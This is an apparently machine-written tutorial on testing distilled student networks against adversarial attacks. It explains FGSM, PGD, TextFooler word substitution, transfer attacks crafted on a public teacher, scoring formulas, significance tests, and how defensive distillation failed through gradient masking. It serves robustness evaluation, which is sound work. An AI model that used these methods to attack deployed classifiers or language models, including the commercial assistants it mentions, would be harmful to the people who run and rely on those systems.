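# Testing the adversarial robustness of distilled student networks with attacks on the student and attacks on its teacher

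## What is a distilled student, and how can it be attacked?

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student is usually small, and the teacher is usually large and accurate. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a film review, and returns a probability for each possible label. When the teacher is a classifier, the student is trained to match its probabilities.

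Adversarial robustness is a separate property that describes how well a network keeps its accuracy when somebody deliberately alters its inputs to cause errors. A tester can measure a student's robustness with a direct attack, crafting the altered inputs against the student itself. In a transfer attack, the tester crafts them against another network, typically the teacher, and then feeds them to the student. The student's accuracy on each set of inputs is evidence about whether the student is safe to use.

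### Why engineers distil

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave the method its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. Training can take a huge amount of computation and need not happen in real time, but a model that serves many users has to be fast and use little computation. They therefore trained a cumbersome model first and transferred what it had learned to a small one. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one trained alone made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's outputs.

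Fabric recognition is a typical current use of distillation. *Cost-Aware Vision-Language Model Arbitration for Fabric Structure Recognition* (2026) describes factory cameras that have no internet connection and for which a teacher with 28.6 million parameters is too large. The student has 4.2 million parameters. Its accuracy on the first sorting task was 95.46%, compared with 97.00% for the teacher, and its processing time was 9.3 milliseconds, compared with 19.8.

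Distillation matters more for language models, because running one over its lifetime typically costs far more than training it. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) list Google's Gemma and Gemini among the model families that have gained from distillation. They also found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if the student's training budget stays below a certain size and the teacher already exists or has other uses. The second condition favours reusing a teacher somebody has already built, which will matter when we discuss attackers.

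### The distillation loss

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per label, a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and raising it flattens the distribution. Suppose a teacher, given a picture of a car, produces logits of 8, 4 and 0 for the labels below (Hinton and colleagues use the same three objects to illustrate this).

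| Label | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 8 | 98.2% | 66.5% |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 1.8% | 24.5% |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.03% | 9.0% |

Changing the temperature doesn't change the ranking of the labels. But at a temperature of 1, the probabilities of the two wrong labels are so close to zero that they hardly affect training, so the student doesn't learn from them that a car looks more like a truck than like a carrot. The student has to reproduce that difference when the temperature is 4.

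Write $p$ for the teacher's probabilities, $q$ for the student's and $y$ for the true label. The loss that the student minimises is then

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\left(-\log q_y^{(1)}\right) + \lambda\, T^2 \sum_i p_i^{(T)} \log \frac{p_i^{(T)}}{q_i^{(T)}}$$

The sum on the right is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two softened distributions agree and grows as they become more different. The left-hand term is the usual penalty for giving the true label too little probability, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Gradients from softened outputs shrink roughly as $1/T^2$, so the factor $T^2$ keeps this balance roughly constant when the temperature changes. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

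Distillation settings vary considerably. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a low weight on the true labels, and the fabric student used a temperature of 4 with a balancing weight of 0.7. For language models, Busbridge and colleagues got their best students at a temperature of 1, and dropping the true labels did not noticeably hurt performance.

A teacher's soft outputs can teach a student about a class the student never saw in training. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the training data of a student that classified digits. After they corrected one bias term, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits.

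### Why clean accuracy is no guide to behaviour under attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. Both clean accuracy and the distillation loss are averages over ordinary inputs. Neither covers the inputs an attacker looks for, which are very close to ordinary ones but chosen because the model fails on them.

Accuracy under attack can be far lower than clean accuracy. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained an ordinary MNIST network to 99.2% clean accuracy, which a single-step attack reduced to 6.4%. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *RoSearch*, found a similar drop in students distilled from BERT, a widely used public language model, from about 90% on clean sentences to 6% to 7% once an attacker could swap words for synonyms.

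### Adversarial examples and budgets

An adversarial example is an input altered within a set limit so that a model gets it wrong. Mądry and colleagues treat the search for one as an optimisation problem. Take an input $x$ with true label $y$, a model with weights $\theta$ and loss $L$, and a set $S$ of permitted changes. The attacker wants

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

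and submits $x + \delta^{*}$. For images, $S$ usually contains every change that moves no single pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. A budget of 8/255 means that a colour value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may move by at most 8. The loss is a stand-in for the attacker's real aim. A higher loss means less probability on the right label, but the attack succeeds only if some wrong label overtakes it. In a direct attack $\theta$ stands for the student's weights, in a transfer attack for the surrogate's (the surrogate being whichever model the attacker crafts on).

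Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain the harm done by such small changes as the sum of many small effects. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values. If a purely linear score gives each value a weight of magnitude 0.01, moving every value by 8/255 in the direction that raises the score raises it by about 0.96. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.02. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for this to work, which would explain why networks that withstand random noise fail against chosen noise.

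### From one gradient step to PGD

The fast gradient sign method, from the same paper, applies this idea directly:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The attacker computes the gradient by backpropagation, as in training, but differentiates with respect to the pixels and keeps the weights fixed. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient. With a budget of 8, a pixel value of 120 becomes 128 if raising it increases the loss, and 112 if lowering it does. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.25, this one step made a network trained by Goodfellow and colleagues misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits.

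A single large step assumes that the gradient points the same way throughout the permitted region. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, drops that assumption by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and the projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the budget back to its nearest edge. For example, suppose a pixel has an original value of 120, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. The attack starts from a random value inside the budget, such as 123. If the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 125, 127 and then 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. If the gradient then becomes negative because the other pixels have also changed, the next value is 126.

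Mądry and colleagues used these settings on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. One of their hardened networks kept 56.1% accuracy against the single-step attack, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps. PGD reached nearly the same final loss when restarted from 100,000 random points around the same image, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This assumes that the gradients are of some use to the attacker.

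Adversarial training, which produced that hardened network, trains a model on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. At each step, PGD searches for a damaging perturbation under the current weights, and training then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed example. This lowers clean accuracy, which was 87.3% here against 95.2% for an ordinarily trained network, and the attacks add computation. Small networks lose the most accuracy, and under a strong PGD adversary, some of the smallest that Mądry and colleagues tried ended up giving every input the same label. This is a concern for distilled students, which are usually small.

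### Attacking text by substitution

Words can't be changed by a small numerical amount such as 8/255, as pixels can, so attacks on text need a different kind of budget and search. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) set the budget as a minimum similarity in meaning between the original sentence and the altered one. Their attack, TextFooler, sends sentences to the target model and uses the confidence scores it returns, so it needs no gradients.

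1. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the right label falls. Words that cause a large fall go to the top of the list, and function words such as "the" drop out.
2. For the top word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms and discards any that are a different part of speech.
3. It tries each remaining candidate in the sentence and rejects those that push the sentence's similarity score below the threshold.
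4. If any candidate changes the model's answer, it keeps the one closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers confidence most and moves to the next word.

In one film review, replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully" reversed a classifier's prediction. The attack cut BERT's accuracy on short reviews of about 20 words from 86.0% to 11.5%, using an average of 166 queries per review. Reviews ten times as long took 1,134 queries. Much of the drop in accuracy depends on the first step, which ranks the words. When Jin and colleagues picked words at random instead, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

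The text budget is looser than the image budget, though. Human judges gave altered film reviews the same label as the originals 92% of the time, so in some of the remaining cases the model may have been right to change its answer. TextFooler also produces clumsy sentences. For example, it altered a sentence about a man showing ransom money to another so that he "testify" the money instead.

### What the attacker may know

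NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the weights, and can run PGD directly on the student. Grey-box attackers have a range of partial knowledge, and may know, say, the architecture but not the weights. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and may only be able to send it queries. Some services return confidence scores, which TextFooler requires. Others return only the final label, which makes the search harder but still feasible. Recent query attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries per example.

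These levels do not correspond exactly to direct and transfer attacks. For example, TextFooler is a direct attack when it makes its examples against the student, even though the attacker cannot see the student's weights.

An attacker who cannot query the student, or does not want to leave a record of queries, needs a surrogate network on which to craft adversarial examples. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats these transfer attacks as one of the two main types of black-box attack, alongside query-based attacks. They work because, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted, networks with different architectures and training data often misclassify the same adversarial example. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) queried the target, trained a substitute on its answers, and then crafted examples on the substitute with full access to its gradients.

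Training a substitute this way is a kind of distillation, with the target as teacher. When the target is a distilled student, it has already been trained to match its own teacher, so the attacker can use that teacher as the substitute. Whether the teacher is a good substitute has to be tested, because two networks can agree on ordinary inputs and still have quite different gradients.

### Public teachers and students on devices

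An attacker who has only the teacher is realistic, because anyone can download a teacher such as BERT and attack it. Guo and colleagues point out that teachers like BERT are well known, while student architectures and distillation methods differ, which makes it harder to attack a student directly.

Android apps offer the closest field evidence. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, extracted 267 models from apps on Google Play. After they set aside 182 identical ones, 43 of the remaining 85 had a structure more than 80% similar to a public pre-trained model. They then attacked ten of these app models with adversarial examples made on the public source model, and 23% of the attempts succeeded, compared with 7% when they picked the source at random. The attack worked better when the app's model was closer to its source. The test was small, with ten images per model,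 and these models were fine-tuned, so they started from the source's actual weights. A distilled student copies only its teacher's behaviour, so these figures may well overstate how often a teacher-based attack would succeed against one.

*SW-ProxyCE* (2026) uses a public encoder to craft attacks on models that read brain signals, and these attacks transfer to private models built on that encoder. Many such systems can be built on the same public encoder, so they share its weaknesses. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran plain PGD on public image models and fooled commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without knowing their architecture or weights.

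A student deployed on a phone can also face white-box attacks. Models are often easy to extract from apps, but the extracted file usually can't be used to compute gradients, so for a time attackers turned to surrogate models. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that converts the file back into a form that supports gradients. Attacks on the converted models succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for attacks using surrogates, and used perturbations a hundred times smaller.

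## How are the two adversarial sets built and scored?

A tester makes two adversarial sets from the same inputs and runs the student on each, to cover both an attacker who has the student and one who has only its teacher.

1. Choose the test inputs and the budget before running any attack. The inputs must be ones that neither network saw in training.
2. Run the student on the unaltered inputs and record, for each one, whether it is right.
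3. Build the direct set. For each input, run the attack on the student's own weights and keep the altered input.
4. Build the transfer set. Use the same inputs and the same budget, but run the attack on the teacher, without consulting the student at any point.
5. Run the student on both sets and record right or wrong for every input, because some of the checks below need more than the averages.
6. Repeat the tests on the teacher and on a network of the student's size that learned without a teacher. Each network needs its own direct set, while the teacher's examples serve for all of them.

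The budget has to be small enough that the true label stays the same. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, sets it at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger photo dataset.

*CARD* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical current protocol for images. It attacks each student directly with the fast gradient sign method, 20 steps of PGD, 20 steps of a variant called CW, and AutoAttack. CW is based on the gap between the correct label's score and the highest score among the other labels. For the transfer tests, the paper runs 100 steps of PGD and of CW on separately trained surrogates and gives every student the same transferred examples. All attacks use a budget of 8/255.

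AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest perturbation that works, and the last needs no gradients. They run in sequence, each on the inputs that no earlier attack has broken. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) specifies that an input counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

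The transfer set also depends on when the attack stops. TextFooler stops as soon as the teacher changes its answer, so its examples may only just cross the teacher's decision boundary and not reach the student's. PGD usually runs for a fixed number of steps and can push examples further. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends transferring examples that the surrogate, here the teacher, gets wrong with high confidence. When the attack fails on the teacher, the tester should still keep its last attempt in the set, since it may fool the student.

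### The formulas

Write $S(x)$ for the label that the student gives to an input $x$. Let $x_i^{S}$ be the version of input $i$ that the attack produced on the student, and $x_i^{T}$ the version it produced on the teacher. With $n$ inputs and true labels $y_i$, the two accuracies are

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{direct}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[S(x_i^{S}) = y_i\right]$$

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{transfer}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[S(x_i^{T}) = y_i\right]$$

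where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Both formulas score the student's answers, and they differ only in the network that the attack ran on. A transfer-attack accuracy therefore means little unless the tester names the surrogate exactly. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, list one surrogate with the same architecture as their teacher but don't state whether it is the teacher.

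Many papers report an attack success rate instead, and they define it in at least two ways. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, divide the number of errors by the number of inputs, which gives one minus the accuracy. Cao, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Black-box Attacks on Deep Learning Apps*, count only the inputs that the target gets right before the attack. Writing $x_i^{A}$ for the output of either attack, their rate is

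$$\text{ASR}_{\text{clean}} = \frac{\#\{i : S(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } S(x_i^{A}) \neq y_i\}}{\#\{i : S(x_i) = y_i\}}$$

This version doesn't credit the attack with mistakes the student already made on clean inputs. But when several networks are compared, each network's rate is computed on a different set of inputs, the ones it gets right when clean. Wang and colleagues avoid this by evaluating only on inputs that every system gets right when clean.

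### Why every attack gives an upper bound

The number a tester would really like to know is the share of inputs on which the student stays right whatever the attacker does within the budget. Let $B(x_i)$ be the set of all permitted versions of input $i$, including the unaltered one. The true worst-case accuracy is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x' \in B(x_i)} \mathbb{1}\left[S(x') = y_i\right]$$

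The minimum is 1 if the student gets every version in the set right, and 0 if it gets even one wrong. An attack picks a single version $x_i^{A}$ from the set. The student's result on that version can't be lower than the minimum over all of them:

$$\min_{x' \in B(x_i)} \mathbb{1}\left[S(x') = y_i\right] \ \le\ \mathbb{1}\left[S(x_i^{A}) = y_i\right]$$

Averaging over the inputs gives $R \le \text{Acc}_A$. This bound holds however the attacker chose $x_i^{A}$, whether by PGD on the student, PGD on the teacher or random noise. Clean accuracy is also an upper bound on $R$, though usually a very loose one.

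A perfect direct attack would find a mistake wherever one exists within the budget, so the student's accuracy under it would equal $R$. Accuracy under a transfer attack with the same budget can't be below $R$. If the student is more accurate under a real direct attack than under the transfer attack, the direct attack has therefore missed mistakes that the teacher's examples caused. The reverse result is less informative, because a direct attack can lower accuracy more than the transfer attack and still be far from perfect.

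The comparison works only if both sets use the same perturbation budget. Wang and colleagues note that transfer studies often use 16/255, at which a perturbation may lower accuracy simply by degrading the image. If a student does worse on the teacher's examples at 16/255 than on its own at 8/255, we can't conclude anything about the direct attack. For text, both sets must use the same similarity threshold and the same rules for substituting words.

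In practice, direct attacks can miss adversarial examples for several reasons. The search may settle on a poor perturbation, and the loss that guides it doesn't exactly measure whether the student is wrong. Suppose one permitted version of an image gives the true label a probability of 40% and three other labels 20% each, while another gives the true label 45% and one rival 50%. An attack that maximises the usual loss would choose the first version, because its true label has the lower probability, even though only the second makes the student answer wrongly. This is one reason to include an attack such as CW, which compares the true label with its rival.

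Computing $R$ exactly is impractical. Croce and colleagues point out that for standard budgets the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Certified methods prove a lower bound on $R$, but the bound is often far too low, especially for a network that wasn't trained for certification.

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define a model's obscurity to an attack as the gap between its true risk and the risk measured with that attack. This gap can be very large. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 75% accuracy against the attack used in its original evaluation but less than 10% against a stronger one. The paper also describes a model that lost almost no accuracy to a transfer attack although its true accuracy under attack was 0%. High accuracy against a transfer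 attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness on its own.

### A worked example

Take 1,000 test inputs. The student gets 900 right when they are clean, 480 after the direct attack and 650 after the transfer attack. It gets 470 right under both attacks. Those figures fix the rest of the table:

| | Right after transfer attack | Wrong after transfer attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after direct attack | 470 | 10 | 480 |
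| Wrong after direct attack | 180 | 340 | 520 |
| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

The student's accuracy is 90.0% on clean inputs, 48.0% under the direct attack and 65.0% under the transfer attack. For 10 inputs, the direct attack failed but the teacher's examples fooled the student. Each of these examples shows that a permitted alteration defeats the student, and the direct attack failed to find one. The averages alone don't reveal this problem because they are in the expected order.

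The tester can therefore lower the bound without running more attacks by counting an input as safe only if the student is right under both attacks. That gives 470 out of 1,000, or 47.0%, whereas taking the lower of the two averages would have given 48.0%. Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring each input by its worst result over all attacks.

They also advise looking at the inputs that only the weaker attack breaks, to see whether they have something in common and why the stronger attack missed them. Here the direct attack found 520 of the 530 known failures, and more random starting points may be enough to find the other 10. A useful follow-up is to double the number of steps and see whether accuracy falls again. If the direct attack had missed 200 inputs instead of 10, gradient masking would be the likelier explanation, and the direct-attack accuracy would be of little use.

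Whatever the repairs, 47.0% remains an upper bound. Some of the 470 inputs may have adversarial examples that neither attack found.

### How the denominator changes the score

Suppose the student gets none of its 100 clean mistakes right after either attack. The direct attack then broke 420 of the 900 inputs that were right to begin with, and the transfer attack broke 250. The success rates depend on which inputs the tester counts:

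| Inputs counted | Direct attack success | Transfer attack success | Transfer divided by direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 52.0% | 35.0% | 0.67 |
| The 900 right when clean | 46.7% | 27.8% | 0.60 |

The last column is a normalised rate that Wang and colleagues use to compare targets of different robustness. It is the transfer attack's success rate divided by the direct attack's. Including inputs that the target misclassifies even without an attack raises this ratio, because they count as successes for both attacks.

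A different choice of denominator has a larger effect. Some testers score the student only on examples that fooled the teacher. Suppose the attack fooled the teacher on 700 of the 1,000 inputs, and the student gets 390 of those 700 and 260 of the other 300 right. The student's accuracy is then about 56% on the 700 examples that fooled the teacher and 65% on all 1,000.

| Result of the attack on the teacher | Inputs | Student right | Student accuracy |
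|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher fooled | 700 | 390 | 55.7% |
| Teacher not fooled | 300 | 260 | 86.7% |
| All inputs | 1,000 | 650 | 65.0% |

For the same student and attack, the conditional score is 55.7% and the unconditional score is 65.0%. The conditional score measures how often a successful attack on the teacher carries over to the student, which matters to an attacker who tries examples on the teacher and submits only those that succeed. The unconditional score covers the whole test set, so it is the one that should be compared with direct-attack accuracy.

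The upper-bound argument doesn't hold if a tester compares a conditional transfer score with an unconditional direct score. If the student had got 300 of the 700 right, along with all of the other 300, its conditional score would be 42.9%. That is below the direct-attack accuracy of 48.0%, which would suggest that the direct attack was faulty. But the unconditional transfer score would be 60.0%, so the direct attack could still be perfect.

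In their tests of students distilled from BERT, Guo and colleagues scored direct attacks over all inputs but transfer attacks only over examples that had fooled the surrogate. By the second method, a student scores zero on the adversarial examples that fooled it, even though its direct-attack accuracy is above zero. Because the two scores cover different inputs, subtracting the direct score from the transfer score does not overstate robustness or risk in any simple way.

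Conditional scores are also hard to compare across teachers. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li et al., 2022), the attack fooled ordinary ImageNet teachers on about 85% of images. The robust CIFAR-10 teacher in the *Collaboratively Guided* experiments was wrong on 15% of images before any attack and on only 42% after PGD. A conditional test with that teacher would use a much smaller set of images, probably with a larger share that are difficult for any network.

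### What the control models isolate

If a student keeps 48% accuracy under direct attack and its teacher keeps 55%, the gap could come from the student's smaller size or its different training. Comparing the student with a network of the same size and architecture trained without a teacher can separate these two causes.

| Networks compared | Attack | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Student and teacher | Direct, on each | Size and distillation together |
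| Student and same-sized control | Direct, on each | The contribution of the teacher |
| Same-sized control and teacher | Direct, on each | Size and architecture, if the training was otherwise the same |
| Student and same-sized control | The teacher's examples | Weaknesses that the student took over from the teacher |
| Student and same-sized control | Examples from an unrelated network | Whether distillation makes transfer attacks in general more effective |

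In *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used TextFooler to attack BERT models on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. The teacher kept 8.1% accuracy, a distilled student with half as many layers kept 6.2%, and a control with as many layers as the student but no distillation kept 4.4%. The smaller size seems to have lowered accuracy under attack, and distillation seems to have offset part of that drop. Without the control, distillation would have looked like the cause of the drop. The student and the control both started from the teacher's first six layers, so comparing them isolates the effect of the distillation loss, not everything that a student can get from a teacher.

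The control's training has to match as well as its size. In the *Collaboratively Guided* experiments, Li and colleagues distilled a robust teacher into ResNet-18, a small image network, and the student kept 52.46% accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Three ResNet-18 networks trained without a teacher could serve as its control:

| Training of the control | Control's accuracy against AutoAttack | Student's advantage |
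|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.00% | 52.46 points |
| Standard adversarial training | 48.04% | 4.42 points |
| Squeeze training, the teacher's own method | 50.01% | 2.45 points |

In the first comparison, the teacher's apparent contribution includes the entire effect of training on adversarial examples. Squeeze training also uses adversarial examples and is how the teacher became robust, so the last row is the fairest estimate of what a teacher adds.

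For transfer attacks, Ojha and colleagues used both controls in the table's last two rows. Examples that had fooled a large teacher also fooled a small network 44.2% of the time when it was trained alone and 48% to 52% of the time when it was distilled from that teacher. To check whether distilled networks are easier to fool with any transferred example, they took another teacher and student and made the examples on an unrelated network. The distilled and independently trained students then failed at similar rates, so the extra failures seem to come from the teacher. Cao and colleagues ran a similar control, which they call a blind attack, using a random pre-trained model as the surrogate.

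### Sampling error and paired tests

A test set is a sample, and another sample of the same size would give slightly different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent inputs:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Score in the worked example | Standard error, 1,000 inputs | Standard error, 10,000 inputs |
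|---|---|---|
| Clean, 90.0% | 0.95 points | 0.30 points |
| Direct attack, 48.0% | 1.58 points | 0.50 points |
| Transfer attack, 65.0% | 1.51 points | 0.48 points |

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured accuracy. For the direct attack, the interval runs from 44.9% to 51.1% with 1,000 inputs and from 47.0% to 49.0% with 10,000, which is about a third as wide. Strong attacks are slow, so testers often use fewer inputs; the original AutoAttack evaluation used only 1,000 images for ImageNet. The formula assumes that the inputs are unrelated. If they come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, the real standard error can be much larger. Miller found one language test where it was three times as large.

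Comparing two networks by their separate confidence intervals discards information. Suppose the student gets 480 of 1,000 inputs right under direct attack and its control gets 455. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the difference of 2.5 percentage points has a standard error of 2.2 points and could easily be chance. But both networks faced attacks on the same 1,000 originals, and many of the same ones are probably easy or hard for both. Wang (2025) explains in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that pairing the results removes this shared variation, so a test can detect smaller differences.

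McNemar's test does this for right and wrong answers. It ignores every input on which the two networks agree and looks only at the disagreements. Let $b$ be the number of inputs that only the student gets right and $c$ the number that only the control gets right. Then

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If $b$ is 65 and $c$ is 40, the statistic is 5.5 and the student's advantage is unlikely to be chance. If $b$ is 250 and $c$ is 225, the gap is still 25 inputs but the statistic is only 1.2. When there are fewer than 25 disagreements, an exact binomial calculation replaces the formula, as in *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026).

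*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) gives an example of two models that score 99.7% and 99.6% on 10,000 inputs. If only the first model is right on 11 inputs and only the second is right on 1, the exact test gives a probability of about 0.6% for a split at least that uneven by chance. If the split is 25 to 15, the probability is about 15%. The accuracies are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to run the test, which is another reason to keep the result for every input.

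Small test sets can also miss real differences. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulated a 2-point gap and found that 500 inputs were too few to detect it reliably. At that size, the gaps that reached significance averaged almost twice the true gap. With 2,000 inputs, the test detected the gap nearly 80% of the time.

Published gains in distillation are often smaller than that. In one *CARD* comparison, Li and colleagues raised a student's accuracy against AutoAttack from 52.75% to 52.92%, which is 17 images out of 10,000. By McNemar's test, that gain is significant only if the two versions of the student disagree on fewer than about 67 images. They probably disagree on more, because the second version trained for 30 more epochs.

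These tests compare two particular trained networks. Retraining with a different random seed would give a slightly different student, so a claim about a distillation method needs several training runs. Xu and colleagues used three, and Ojha and colleagues used two. A larger test set narrows the interval around the measured accuracy, but if the attack is weak, that accuracy may still be far above the true worst case.

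## How can a student look robust when it is not?

The best-known case of a weak attack making a network look robust involves distillation itself.

### Defensive distillation

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed defensive distillation, which uses distillation to protect a network against adversarial perturbations. It doesn't shrink the network, because the teacher and the student have the same architecture.

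1. Train the teacher on the true labels with the softmax at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run the teacher on the training images and record its softened probabilities.
3. Train the student to match those probabilities at the same high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 when the student goes into use.

The test was a saliency map attack, which uses the network's gradients to choose a few pixels and changes each of them by a large amount. The attack could change at most 112 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit. It tried to get each of 100 test images classified as each of the nine wrong digits, for 900 attempts per network.

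| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

At a temperature of 100, only 4 of the 900 attack attempts on MNIST succeeded, and clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

Papernot and colleagues explained this as smoothing. For fixed logits, raising the temperature makes the softmax output less sensitive to the input, and they expected the trained weights to preserve this low sensitivity when the temperature was set back to 1. Their measurements seemed to support this. On 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the student's average gradient was smaller than $10^{-40}$, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network. They said the argument still needed further formal analysis.

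*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) added a second attack, the fast gradient sign method. Distillation at a temperature of 100 reduced the attack's success rate on MNIST from 88.03% to under 1.5%. Both attacks depend on the student's gradients, but the defence now looked general because the first attack changes a few pixels a lot, while the second changes every pixel a little.

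### How the defence fell

The first break of defensive distillation needed only small changes to the saliency map attack. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the student's logits by the training temperature before computing gradients, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The attack then succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and needed more pixels. Distillation had clearly not made the network stronger, though these results don't show that it made the network weaker, because Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

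Carlini and Wagner then introduced three new attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). One searches for the perturbation that changes the fewest pixels, another for the one with the smallest Euclidean length, and the third for the one whose largest single change is smallest. All three attacks succeeded on every image tested, for distilled students on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

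When an attack has no limit on how much it can change an input, the size of the perturbations is better evidence about robustness than a 100% success rate, because a large enough change can defeat any classifier. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.18 for the distilled student and 0.16 for an ordinary network. When Carlini and Wagner varied the training temperature from 1 to 100, its correlation with the average distance to an adversarial example was −0.05, so a higher temperature gave no extra protection.

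They also broke the defence without using the student's gradients. They attacked an ordinary network, perturbing each input until the logit for the wrong label exceeded every other logit by a chosen margin. At a margin of 40, every adversarial example transferred to the distilled student. An ordinary target needed a margin of only about 20, so distillation had made transfer somewhat harder. However, a wider margin also takes a larger perturbation, so the two targets weren't compared at equal perturbation budgets.

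Papernot and McDaniel (2017) acknowledged both failures in *Extending Defensive Distillation*. They kept the temperature at 1 and gave the student an extra "outlier" label for suspicious inputs. To decide how much probability the outlier label should get, they ran each training image through the teacher 20 times with random neurons switched off and measured how much the logits varied. The new student had 97.28% clean accuracy on MNIST, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network. It correctly classified or flagged a large share of the examples with small perturbations, but an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's method could still evade it at some settings.

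Papernot and McDaniel then tried transfer attacks from both defended and undefended surrogates. The transfer attacks caused about as many errors as the direct attacks, which they took as a sign that the new student's gradients were sound. They called the evaluation preliminary, and it covered only MNIST.

### Why the gradients vanished

Consider just two labels, and let $g$ be the true label's logit minus the other one's. The gradient that guides an attack on the usual loss is

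$$\nabla_x L = -\frac{1}{1+e^{g}}\,\nabla_x g$$

The fraction is the probability that the student assigns to the wrong label. For an ordinary network with a gap of 5, it is about 0.007, and the attack can use the gradient.

During training at a temperature of 100, the softmax divides every logit by 100. To be just as confident, the student has to learn a gap of 500. When the temperature goes back to 1, the division stops but the gap remains 500, and the fraction falls to about $10^{-217}$. The common 32-bit format can't hold positive numbers smaller than about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero.

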